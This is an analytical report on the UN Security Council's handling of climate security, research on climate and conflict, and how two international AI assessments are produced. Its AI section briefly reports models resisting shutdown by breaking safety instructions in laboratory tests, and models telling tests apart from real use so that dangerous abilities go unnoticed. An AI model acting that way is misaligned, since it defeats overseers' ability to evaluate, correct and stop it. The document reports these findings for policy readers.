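Members agreed on a presidential statement after Russia dropped its resistance at a late stage. They expressed concern that climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats to international peace and security". The wording is even more cautious than that of the HIV resolution of 2000, because the danger is remote as well as conditional, and climate change only worsens existing threats. Members also answered the objection about competence by recognising the responsibilities of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, and by calling the UN climate convention the key instrument for addressing climate change. They did not cite the IPCC. They asked the Secretary-General to include relevant climate information in reports on particular conflicts, a request similar to a proposal Slovakia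 had made in 2007.

The Council found it easier to discuss climate change in one region than worldwide. In March 2017 members visited the Lake Chad basin, where the armed group Boko Haram was active, and on 31 March they unanimously adopted resolution 2349. Most of the resolution concerns the fighting and the humanitarian crisis. In one paragraph, members recognised that climate and ecological change, "among other factors", were harming the region's stability through drought, water scarcity, land degradation and food insecurity, and they called for adequate risk assessments. They did not cite the IPCC here either. The passage served as a model for later texts. According to PBS, by 2021 the Council had mentioned destabilising effects of warming in several African countries and Iraq.

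The IPCC is most certain about the globe as a whole and less certain about any one region, which makes its reports difficult to apply to the Council's decisions, most of which concern particular countries. The paragraph on Lake Chad is an example. The lake shrank drastically in the 1970s and 1980s, but later satellite studies found that it had not kept shrinking, so the image of a steadily vanishing lake overstated the hazard at the time of the vote. Drought and erratic rainfall could still do harm around a lake of stable size.

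On 25 January 2019, three months after an IPCC special report on warming of 1.5°C, the Dominican Republic held a debate on climate-related disasters at which the WMO briefed the Council for the first time. Pavel Kabat, the WMO's chief scientist, told members that climate change was undoing gains in nutrition, adding to the potential for conflict over water and displacing more people. Like Margaret Chan on Ebola in 2014, he went beyond describing the hazard and linked it to security himself. Members produced no text this time.

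### The draft of December 2021

Germany prepared a thematic resolution in summer 2020, but it never came to a vote because diplomats expected an American veto. Ireland and Niger tried again in 2021, when President Biden was in office. Their draft was narrower than Germany's and focused on operations the Council had mandated, according to *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council agenda*, a commentary from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI). The draft would have made climate-related security risk a central part of the UN's conflict-prevention strategies. It also asked the Secretary-General to report within two years on the effects of climate change in countries and regions already on the Council's agenda (Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change*, 2022).

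The sponsors could cite the first volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, published in August 2021, in which the panel called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in September that the report was a "code red for humanity".

China, India and Russia jointly objected when the sponsors put the draft under silence procedure. The sponsors met Russia several times between 30 November and 3 December, and apparently met all three countries on 6 December, without success (Security Council Report, 2021). According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, France feared that a Russian veto would set back the issue and urged Ireland to avoid a confrontation, while the United States seems to have favoured a tougher line. On 13 December twelve members voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The draft had 113 co-sponsors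 (Security Council Report's *S/2021/990*, 2021).

None of the three objectors disputed the hazard, and their remarks about evidence concerned its link to security. Interfax's *Russia votes against draft UN resolution on climate* (2021) carried a statement in which the Russian mission said it fully shared the concerns about the effects of climate change on the planet. According to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the draft an attempt to divert attention from the deep-rooted causes of conflict in the countries concerned. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accepted that climate change could affect peace but argued that environmental degradation, food shortages and the unfair distribution of resources were more likely causes of conflict. However, warming can itself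 degrade land and cut harvests, and the sponsors argued that it contributes to conflict through those effects.

India's ambassador, T.S. Tirumurti, warned that an "over-simplification" of the causes of conflict could mislead, and said India had therefore supported a separate draft about the Sahel, according to the Indian news site The Wire. This suggests that India objected less to the idea of a climate risk than to a general rule about it.

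The objections about competence were broader. The three governments argued that the climate convention already had a specific mandate, and that a second process in the Council would "sow the seeds of discord" among UN members. Nebenzia feared that the Council could put any country on its agenda "under the climate pretext", since every country feels the effects of climate change. This is a reasonable worry about a body that can impose sanctions, although the draft asked mainly for analysis and a report, and covered places already on the agenda. Zhang suggested that the Council continue to deal with climate country by country, as it had since 2017.

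India and China made much the same argument about fairness as Egypt had in 2007. Tirumurti said the draft would give responsibility to a body that did not work by consensus or reflect developing countries' interests, and that rich countries, which owed $1 trillion in climate finance, were trying to evade their obligations. Zhang said the draft could give rich countries new excuses. Kenya shared part of this grievance and, although it voted for the text, declined to co-sponsor it. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, recalled that African states had just had to "swallow a bitter pill" at the Glasgow climate summit, and that some of the governments now pressing hardest for a resolution had agreed to this.

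The sponsors and their allies answered the point about competence best. Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not one on climate. Vietnam's delegate accepted that the convention was the main forum but saw no reason for this to exclude the Council. The United States argued that only the Council could build climate risks into peacekeeping, which is true of peacekeeping mandates, since the Council writes them. Estonia's delegate repeated the islands' argument that climate change threatens the existence of some states.

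The sponsors' case was weaker on evidence. Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, called the scientific data on the link compelling, but the support she cited came from political bodies, including the African Union and the European Union. Before the vote she had also said "We need to better understand this link", according to The New Arab's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on climate change as global security threat*. The two statements are compatible if one thinks that the link exists but its workings are unclear, and the report that the draft requested could have helped to explain them. But an ambassador looking for a reason to vote no could cite the admission. The sponsors had nothing to offer on fairness, because the Council cannot provide climate finance.

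### What difference the IPCC made

| Council meeting | The IPCC's latest conclusion on human influence as the cause of recent warming | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | "Very likely" the main cause (February 2007) | Debate, no text |
| July 2011 | The same | Presidential statement |
| March 2017 | "Extremely likely" the main cause, at least 95% (2013) | Resolution 2349, on Lake Chad |
| January 2019 | The same, with a special report on 1.5°C (October 2018) | WMO briefing and debate, no text |
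| December 2021 | "Unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet (August 2021) | Draft resolution, vetoed |

Speakers cited the IPCC often in 2007, but Council members left it out of the 2011 statement and the Lake Chad resolution. In the UN's summary of the 2021 vote, no speaker on either side mentions it. Speakers had little need to cite it by then, because nobody at the meeting disputed that the planet was warming.

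The IPCC's assessments always came before the Council's decisions but do not explain the timing of those decisions. Members reached their only general agreement in 2011, four years after the latest assessment, and failed to agree in December 2021, four months after the IPCC's strongest finding to that point. The choices of individual governments explain the timing better. The United Kingdom, Germany and the Dominican Republic each used a turn in the presidency to raise the subject, and Niger held the presidency when members failed to agree in 2021. The United Kingdom circulated its 2007 concept paper a day before governments approved the IPCC volume on impacts, although the volume on physical science was already public.

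No state is on record as having changed its position because of an IPCC finding. China moved from a formal objection to an abstention within a few weeks in 2021, which Crisis Group found striking, but Zhang explained the vote in terms of equity and the proper forum. India and China raised much the same objections in 2021 as they had in 2007, while the IPCC's confidence rose from "very likely" to "unequivocal". Greater certainty about the hazard could not answer those objections, because both governments had already conceded the hazard. The IPCC's reports closed off one line of argument, so governments that opposed the Council's involvement had to rely on other grounds, of which they had several.

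### Working without a mandate

Supporters of Council action had meanwhile found ways to work without a resolution. In 2018 the UN's political affairs department, development programme and environment programme created the Climate Security Mechanism, a small team that relies on voluntary contributions from governments. The UN's peace operations department joined later. The team helps UN staff to analyse how climate interacts with conflict in a particular country, and has published a method for this. The work is close to what Belgium asked for in 2007. The IPCC's main weakness as a source for the Council is that its global findings rarely bear on the renewal of a particular mission's mandate, and the team's country-level analysis makes up for this.

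In 2020 Germany and nine other Council members set up an informal expert group on climate and security. Its diplomats discuss one country or region at a time with UN officials, beginning with Somalia, where the UN mission was also the first to receive a climate security adviser. Because the group is informal, Russia could not veto its creation, but the group also cannot make decisions and leaves little public record from which to judge whether its discussions change the wording of mandates. It also depends on elected members taking an interest, and they leave the Council after two years.

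Public debates continued after the veto. Malta held one on sea-level rise in February 2023, and Guyana held one on climate and food insecurity in February 2024. Neither led to an agreed text, and no general resolution on climate and security is known to have followed by early December 2026. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, had described the main purpose of the 2021 draft as the symbolic one of establishing the subject on the Council's agenda, as resolution 1325 did for women, peace and security in 2000.

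Since 2025 the United States has changed its position more than any other country. It missed the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou in March 2025, its first absence from a plenary since the panel was founded, and another in Lima that October. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from the IPCC and from the UN climate convention (Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The IPCC is not a treaty and has no formal procedure for leaving, so a government can simply stop attending, nominating authors and paying (Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit, 2026). The United States had supplied about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. American scientists remain involved, and 55 of the seventh assessment's authors work at institutions in the United States.

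The approval sessions matter more to the Council than the money. American delegates helped approve every summary up to the end of the sixth assessment, so their government has formally agreed to those findings. If the United States stays away, it will have no say in the wording of the seventh assessment, and its diplomats will be free to dispute the hazard in the Council without contradicting a text their government approved. The United States voted for the 2021 draft resolution. Russia wanted at the time to leave the subject to the UN climate convention, which Washington has now also decided to quit.

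## Does climate change cause conflict? The research behind the dispute

Russia could veto the 2021 draft and still accept that the planet is warming, because the claim that warming leads to war needs separate evidence. Climate scientists can check their account of warming against physics and a long record of temperatures. To show that warming leads to war, researchers have to show that people fight more when the climate changes, and separate that effect from the effects of poverty, weak government and old grievances. They cannot run an experiment, and since 2009 they have argued about how best to approximate one. Most now accept that climate has some effect on fighting within countries, but they still dispute how large the effect is and how much of it comes from human emissions rather than natural variation in the climate.

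### Hot years and African civil wars

Satyanath, Burke and colleagues (2009) shaped the debate with *Warming Increases Risk of Civil War in Africa*. They studied sub-Saharan Africa from 1981 to 2002 and counted a country as having a civil war in any year when battles killed more than 1,000 people. In a year 1°C warmer than usual, the chance of such a war rose by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 11%. Combined with climate projections, this implied roughly 54% more armed conflict by 2030, and 393,000 more battle deaths if future wars were as deadly as recent ones.

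The team compared each country with itself in warmer and cooler years. Comparing hot countries with cool ones would prove little, since hot countries are on average poorer and less democratic. The team gave each country its own constant (a "fixed effect") to account for characteristics that do not change, and removed steady trends because temperatures and wars had both been rising. The remaining year-to-year variation in weather is close to random and outside any government's control. If wars are more common in the hot years, heat is a plausible cause.

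Buhaug, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, tried other measures of drought, heat and war in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars* (2010) and found that climate variability predicted armed conflict poorly. Ethnic exclusion, weak economies and the end of the Cold War explained the wars better. According to the summary in *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence*, Buhaug also objected to the fixed effects, the threshold of 1,000 deaths a year and the choice of decades. Temperatures kept rising after 2000 while African wars became less common.

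The original team replied in *Climate and Civil War* (Burke, Dykema and colleagues, 2010), objecting mainly to how Buhaug handled income. Some of his models left out the country constants, and others controlled for the previous year's income. If heat leads to war by ruining harvests and so lowering income, controlling for income removes part of the effect the model is supposed to measure. When the team put Buhaug's preferred climate data into its own design, the estimated effect of a 1°C rise roughly doubled.

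Burke's team had the stronger argument about method but conceded limits to how widely their finding applied. The link with temperature was weaker when they included conflicts with as few as 25 deaths, and country data seemed to show little effect outside Africa. For 2003 to 2008 they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. This may be because African incomes grew six times as fast in those years as between 1981 and 2002, though six years with few large wars are a weak test. Their forecast for 2030 had assumed that Africa would keep responding to heat as it did in the 1980s and 1990s, but within a year they could not say whether it would.

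### Sixty studies and one average

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013) then asked whether the pattern held more widely. For *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, they collected 60 studies on subjects ranging from drivers honking their horns in hot weather to riots, civil wars and the fall of ancient empires. They included only studies that followed the same population over time, and reanalysed some of the data that did not meet this standard.

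To combine results in different units, they expressed each as the percentage change in conflict when the local climate moved by one standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year departs from the average for that place. For a change of that size towards warmer weather or more extreme rainfall, the median effect was 4% more violence between individuals and 14% more between groups. Giving more weight to precise studies lowered these figures to 2.3% and 11.1%. In all 27 modern estimates for temperature, warmer conditions were associated with more conflict. Since almost every inhabited place was likely to warm by more than two standard deviations by 2050, they warned of a large increase in violence.

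They were more careful about causes than some who cited them. They did not conclude that climate was the sole or even the primary cause of conflict, and they could not explain how climate affected it. They compared their position with that of doctors in the 1930s, who had statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer long before anyone could explain why. Results for conflict between groups also varied a good deal. They estimated that in about a tenth of the distribution of effects, warmer or more extreme conditions went with less fighting.

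Twenty-six researchers objected to the average itself in *One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014). They pointed out that 19 of the 22 studies of modern conflict between groups included African countries, so many of them were partly counting the same wars, which made the average look more precise than it was. The sample also mixed land invasions with civil wars, and heatwaves with the global El Niño cycle. The average used only one climate measure from each study, often the one with the strongest effect, and left out later papers that had revisited the same question and reached different results.

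Buhaug and colleagues reran the analysis for civil wars only, using all the main climate measures from the period before the fighting. The median effect fell to 3.5%, and the range of plausible values included large effects in both directions. When they instead used weather from the same period as the fighting, the estimate rose somewhat but was still indistinguishable from zero. They had little confidence in their own average either, because it too combined studies of different places at different scales.

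The exchange ended without agreement. In *Reconciling Climate-Conflict Meta-Analyses*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014) replied that the critics had misclassified studies and made coding and statistical errors, and that correcting these left the original result intact. In *Climate and conflict*, Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014) admitted one minor coding error but kept their main objections. *Climate and Conflict*, a further review by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2014), estimated that conflict between groups rises by 11.3% for each standard deviation increase in temperature. Much of the gap between 3.5% and 11% depends on which conflicts are counted. The critics' narrower sample is more relevant to the Council, whose work is closer to civil war than to land invasions, but it also gives a less precise estimate.

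### Where researchers look

The evidence also depends on which countries researchers choose to study. In 2018 Courtland Adams and three colleagues reviewed publications in English on climate and conflict and counted how often each country was discussed. Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths since 1989 came up almost three times as often as the rest, and Kenya and Sudan headed the list. The team then looked for the ten countries ranked highest on an index of exposure to climate change and the ten ranked highest on an index of losses from extreme weather. Eleven of the 20 did not appear in the publications at all, including Kiribati, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands, although Pacific islands had done more than most countries to bring the subject to the Council.

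Researchers also gave extra attention to former British colonies, perhaps because their weather records are better. Social scientists call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there. People who start with a war and look back for a drought will often find one, but they will learn little about places that had a drought and stayed at peace.

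Political Violence at a Glance's *The Sophomore Curse* quotes Hsiang's complaint that the 2018 article insinuated bias without showing that anyone had made an error. This is a fair defence of the large statistical studies, which include many peaceful years, but a weaker one of studies of a single war. A later paper, *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, found that countries under more climate stress do get more attention, and that the streetlight effect is stronger than Adams and colleagues thought.

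The Syrian war is the best-known case of researchers starting with a conflict and looking back for a climate cause. In *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent* (2015), Colin Kelley and colleagues argued that the drought of 2007 to 2010 caused widespread crop failure and drove farming families into the cities shortly before the uprising. They estimated that human influence on the climate made a three-year drought of that severity two to three times more likely. The finding about the drought is fairly strong. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Syria's Drought Likely Its Most Severe in More than 900 Years* describes later tree-ring research that compared the drought with a much longer record than weather stations can provide.

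The evidence is much weaker for the later steps, from failed crops to migration and from migration to war. Jan Selby and other critics disputed how many people had moved because of the drought and whether the migrants had much to do with the protests. Jordan and Lebanon had the same drought but no war on that scale. Kelley's team wrote in The Global Observatory that it was "impossible to know" whether the rapid migration had been a primary or substantial factor, and also blamed the government's farming policies and slow response. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, credit the critics with correcting the strong claims, but cite recent evidence that low rainfall was one cause, alongside others that were presumably more important.

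### What eleven experts agreed on

After ten years of dispute, *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) used a different method, expert elicitation. In these structured interviews, specialists put probabilities on their own judgements and explain what could prove them wrong. The organisers considered about 65 researchers and invited 12, chosen to cover several disciplines and opposing views. Eleven accepted, including Burke and Buhaug, whom New Security Beat called the two "most vociferous" opponents in the debate. Each answered questions for six to eight hours. The group then met for two days, after which members could revise their answers.

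The experts considered only organised armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century were between 3% and 20%, and each expert's range included 10%. Of 16 causes, they ranked four as especially influential: low economic development, weak state capability, inequality between groups and a recent history of war. They ranked climate low and judged its influence the most uncertain of the 16.

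They also estimated how often climate raises the risk substantially, which meant severe and widespread effects.

| Conditions | Average estimate of a substantial increase in risk | Lowest and highest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts to date | 5% of conflicts | 0 to 15% |
| About 2°C of warming | 13% probability | Not given in the article's text |
| About 4°C of warming | 26% probability | 10 to 50% |

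For the two future cases, the experts had to imagine today's societies in a hotter world, with no growth in income or improvement in government. The figures are therefore estimates of how exposed present societies would be, not predictions of how many wars will happen. The estimates for 4°C vary widely because nobody has observed a world that warm. The experts were more confident that governments could reduce the danger. On average, they estimated a 67% chance that investment in addressing the known causes of war would lower the climate-related risk, falling to 57% at 4°C.

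Hulme, a geographer, objected in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the study by Mach and colleagues blurs "climate" with climate change. Their range of 3% to 20% includes natural variation, such as El Niño and ordinary droughts, along with long-term warming, so it is not an estimate of what emissions have done. The study is also an elicitation of informed opinion, which is good evidence of where a divided field agrees but adds no new observations.

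### From averages to conditions

Researchers now focus less on whether climate causes conflict in general and more on where it does. Xie and colleagues report growing agreement that drought raises the risk of violence where there are no wells or irrigation, where people depend on farming, or where the state excludes an ethnic group. The effect is generally stronger for riots and communal fighting than for major civil wars. Burke's team had found almost the reverse for heat in Africa, with a clearer link to the largest wars. The results may differ because drought and heat affect conflict differently.

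More rain can also make fighting easier, because rebels have more food or cattle raiders can hide in thick vegetation. Floods and storms can weaken a government and embolden its opponents, but when they hurt the armed groups, fighting tends to ease in the short term. The average effect across such cases may be close to zero even if climate matters a great deal in some of them.

The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) distinguishes a direct route from climate to conflict, in which heat makes people more aggressive or scarcity sets groups against each other, from an indirect one through lost harvests, hardship and migration. Strong institutions can lower the risk. The October 2025 review *The nexus of climate and conflict in the Lake Chad Region* found that before 2012 researchers tended to describe climate as driving conflict there, while recent studies give weight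 to corruption, population pressure, food prices and failing livelihoods. The Council's 2017 paragraph on Lake Chad is in line with the newer work.

### Two chapters and a later verdict

Two chapters in the same volume of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment (2014) reflected the two sides of the academic dispute. Chapter 12, on human security, concluded that research as a whole did not show a "strong positive relationship between warming and armed conflict", a passage that Buhaug and colleagues quote against Hsiang. Chapter 19, on emerging risks, to which Hsiang was a contributing author, stated with medium confidence that numerous statistical studies had found a large influence of climate variability on violent conflict. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since the first is about warming and the second about variability, but a diplomat could have quoted either to dispute the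 other.

The summary that governments approved took a middle position, stating with medium confidence that climate change can indirectly increase the risk of civil war and violence between groups by amplifying known causes such as poverty and economic shocks. Governments had accepted a cautious version of the link between climate change and security seven years before the 2021 vote, in a text that any of them could have delayed.

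The Sixth Assessment's volume on impacts came out in February 2022, eleven weeks after the veto. According to its summary, non-climatic factors are the dominant drivers of existing conflicts within states. Extreme weather has made such conflicts slightly longer, more severe or more frequent in some regions, but the statistical association is weak. The summary also projects that at higher levels of warming, weather extremes, especially drought, will increasingly affect violent conflict within states. The IPCC assigns medium confidence to both findings. They are compatible with the argument the Russian ambassador made in December.

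### One war among fifty-seven

Even if heat raises the average risk of civil war, that doesn't establish whether it caused a particular war. If 50 civil wars normally break out in every 1,000 country-years (50 countries over 20 years, for example), and a temperature rise of one standard deviation increases the risk by 14%, there will be 57 wars in the same number of hotter country-years. All 57 will have leaders, grievances and weapons behind them, and it is impossible to tell from the statistics which seven would not have happened without the heat.

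| Effect per standard deviation | Wars in 1,000 hot country-years | Share that heat added |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (median, Buhaug and colleagues) | About 52 | 1 in 30 |
| 11.1% (weighted average, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel) | About 56 | 1 in 10 |
| 14% (median, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel) | 57 | 1 in 8 |
| 32% (near the top of their range) | 66 | 1 in 4 |

These shares could mislead. Heat may also prevent some wars, because scarcity can lead people to cooperate or make it harder to keep an army in the field. If heat started ten wars and prevented three, the total would still be 57, but heat would have caused ten of them. Heat may also only bring forward wars that would have broken out a year or two later. The risk may be concentrated in certain countries, too. If all seven extra wars broke out in farming countries that exclude an ethnic group, the share there would be far above one in eight, and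 elsewhere it would be zero.

Estimating the share of wars attributable to human emissions requires another step. If emissions had doubled the odds of such a hot year, half of those years would have happened anyway, so the share attributable to emissions would also halve, to about one in sixteen. To say more about a particular war, an investigator needs evidence from that war, such as whether harvests failed, whether the people who lost them joined the fighting, and why a neighbour with the same weather stayed at peace.

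### What a resolution could say

This evidence would support saying in a preamble that climate variability and extremes can increase the risk of armed conflict within states, especially where poverty, exclusion and weak government already make conflict likely. Governments have approved much the same wording in the IPCC. The evidence would also support a request for risk assessments in particular countries, because the effects depend heavily on local conditions and a peacekeeping mission can plan for droughts that set herders against farmers.

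The research cannot support a claim that climate change caused a particular war, or any figure for the share of wars due to emissions. It also covers little about wars between states. Most of the studies concern violence within states, and Xie and colleagues left out interstate war because researchers consider a climate link less likely there. An unconditional finding that climate change is a threat to the peace under Article 39 would go well beyond what researchers have established, although the Charter would not stop Council members from making one.

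China argued in 2021 that other causes of conflict matter more than climate, and Mach's experts ranked them the same way. That ranking alone does not justify leaving climate out of the Council's mandates, because members already include many things that are not the main cause of a war. None of these studies tests the Pacific islands' claim, which does not depend on anyone going to war.

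## How the two international AI assessments are made

No government approves the text of either international assessment of AI, whereas governments approve the IPCC's main conclusions line by line. A team of independent writers decides the final text of the International AI Safety Report, and the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) decide the final text of theirs. Both groups therefore work much faster than the IPCC. The AI Safety Report has appeared yearly since 2025, and the UN AI Panel published its first report four months after its first meeting. But a diplomat who dislikes a finding can reject it without contradicting anything their own government has accepted.

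### The AI Safety Report and the governments behind it

In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and asked for a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a Turing Award winner, has chaired the work from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. Between the full editions, the team published two shorter updates. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities. The second, which Bengio wrote with 68 co-authors, covered safeguards and risk management and came out in November (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

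More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and companies and civil society organisations. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the advisory panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and makes no policy recommendations. Government nominees can object to a sentence but, unlike IPCC delegations, cannot hold it up. The British government has more practical involvement than any other, because its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

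Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the United Nations each nominated an adviser. Some nominees work for government research bodies. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu of CSIRO, its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. Of the Security Council's permanent members, China, France and the United Kingdom nominated advisers, but Russia and the United States did not. The United States had backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one, as Bengio confirmed when it came out.

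None of the ten elected members of the 2026 Council nominated its own adviser either, although Denmark, Greece and Latvia belong to the EU, which did. The five states joining in January 2027 did not nominate one either, so twelve of the fifteen Council governments have no nominee of their own this year and the same will be true next year. Nomination is also a weak form of support, since the text does not commit the governments that helped to produce it.

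### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered.

They found good evidence that criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, but little systematic data on how often. Criminals and state-linked attackers were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent, a system that acts with little human supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The writers could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

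They report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, and the writers found it hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back.

The International AI Safety Report's malfunctions category covered both everyday failures, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so companies could miss a dangerous ability before releasing a model.

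In their summary, the writers use ordinary words such as "uncertain" and "plausible" to express confidence, whereas IPCC authors use fixed scales. They consider the evidence robust for AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities. They think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and illustrate the range with four OECD scenarios. A diplomat can learn from this that loss of control is a less certain danger than fraud, but not how likely the writers think loss of control is.

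### How the Assembly created the UN AI Panel

Governments promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the United Nations in September 2024. The UN General Assembly set the Panel's terms in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Panel's main product is one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which it presents at a new annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It can also issue thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution does not mention the Security Council.

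The Panel also may not study military AI. In the June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), negotiators wrote only that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain, which described its subject but did not restrict the scientists' work. In the United Nations' July draft, they wrote that the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue "are limited to" that domain, and the Assembly kept this stricter wording.

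The Secretary-General ran an open call for members and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. He weighed expertise, geography, gender and government nominations, then recommended all 40 members to the General Assembly. The list could not include UN employees or more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests.

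The Assembly appointed all 40 members of the Panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to return to its core missions, including international peace and security. It objected to the UN doing this work at all, and the summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* contains no American criticism of the candidates' scientific ability.

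Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine supported the Panel but had reservations about the expert Russia nominated, citing possible conflicts of interest, including links to a large state-owned bank. The British delegate asked the new members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

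Every permanent member of the Council has at least one national on the Panel, and China and the United States each have two. Of the ten elected members in 2026, Latvia and Pakistan each have one. These experts do not speak for their governments and have promised not to take instructions from them. The UN secretariat helps with drafting and logistics, but the Panel does not submit its findings to the UN for review or approval.

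### The preliminary report of July 2026

On 3 March 2026 the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel met in Madrid in April, held more than 60 virtual meetings and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

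The members supported it partly with test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level science test, the best models answered about 95% of questions correctly, so the test could no longer be used to distinguish between the strongest models. Meanwhile, the institutions that might examine models independently were still "embryonic".

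On loss of control, they wrote that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. They warned that the gap between capabilities and risk management might lead to catastrophic outcomes. At one point, their only reference for the lack of reliable methods is a theoretical paper from 2015, which is older than any of these systems. The laboratory findings are recent and more relevant, but they come from artificial situations.

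Much of the rest concerns inequality between countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, and companies in these two countries make almost all the leading models. Most other governments cannot inspect the systems they depend on. Most models work well in only a handful of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, a machine translation rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

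The members also covered harm to individuals, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and deaths linked to chatbots that encouraged users' suicidal thoughts. They gave similar attention to AI's benefits. AI had helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, which prevented blindness because a network of clinics treated those who tested positive.

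The 40 members did not agree on everything. They described the text as a "broad consensus" and said that no member had to endorse every point. They also affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". They did not record who disagreed or about what. Their account of the process gives the number of meetings but does not explain how they settled arguments, which the British delegate had asked about.

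They were more open about disagreement between studies. For example, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. They also listed subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI would help people outside governments to make biological weapons and whether existing rules and voluntary commitments work. The list gave only examples, so the absence of loss of control does not show that they considered that question settled.

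The next annual report is due at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Before then, the members can issue briefs. In September 2026 they issued their first brief in response to a particular event, an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July they had announced briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, and possible briefs on space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets.

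### The AI bodies beside the WHO and the IPCC

| | WHO emergency declaration | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | The Director-General convenes a committee | Elected bureaus, mainly from government nominees | The chair's team writes; governments nominate only advisers | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints |
| Who approves the text | The Director-General decides | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writers; the chair has ultimate responsibility | The members, by broad consensus |
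| How often | When an event requires it | Every five to seven years, with special reports between | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs at any time |
| Formal alarm | Yes, at two levels | No | No | No, but a brief can serve as a warning |
| Duty to report to the Security Council | None | None | None | None; reports to the Dialogue and updates the Assembly |

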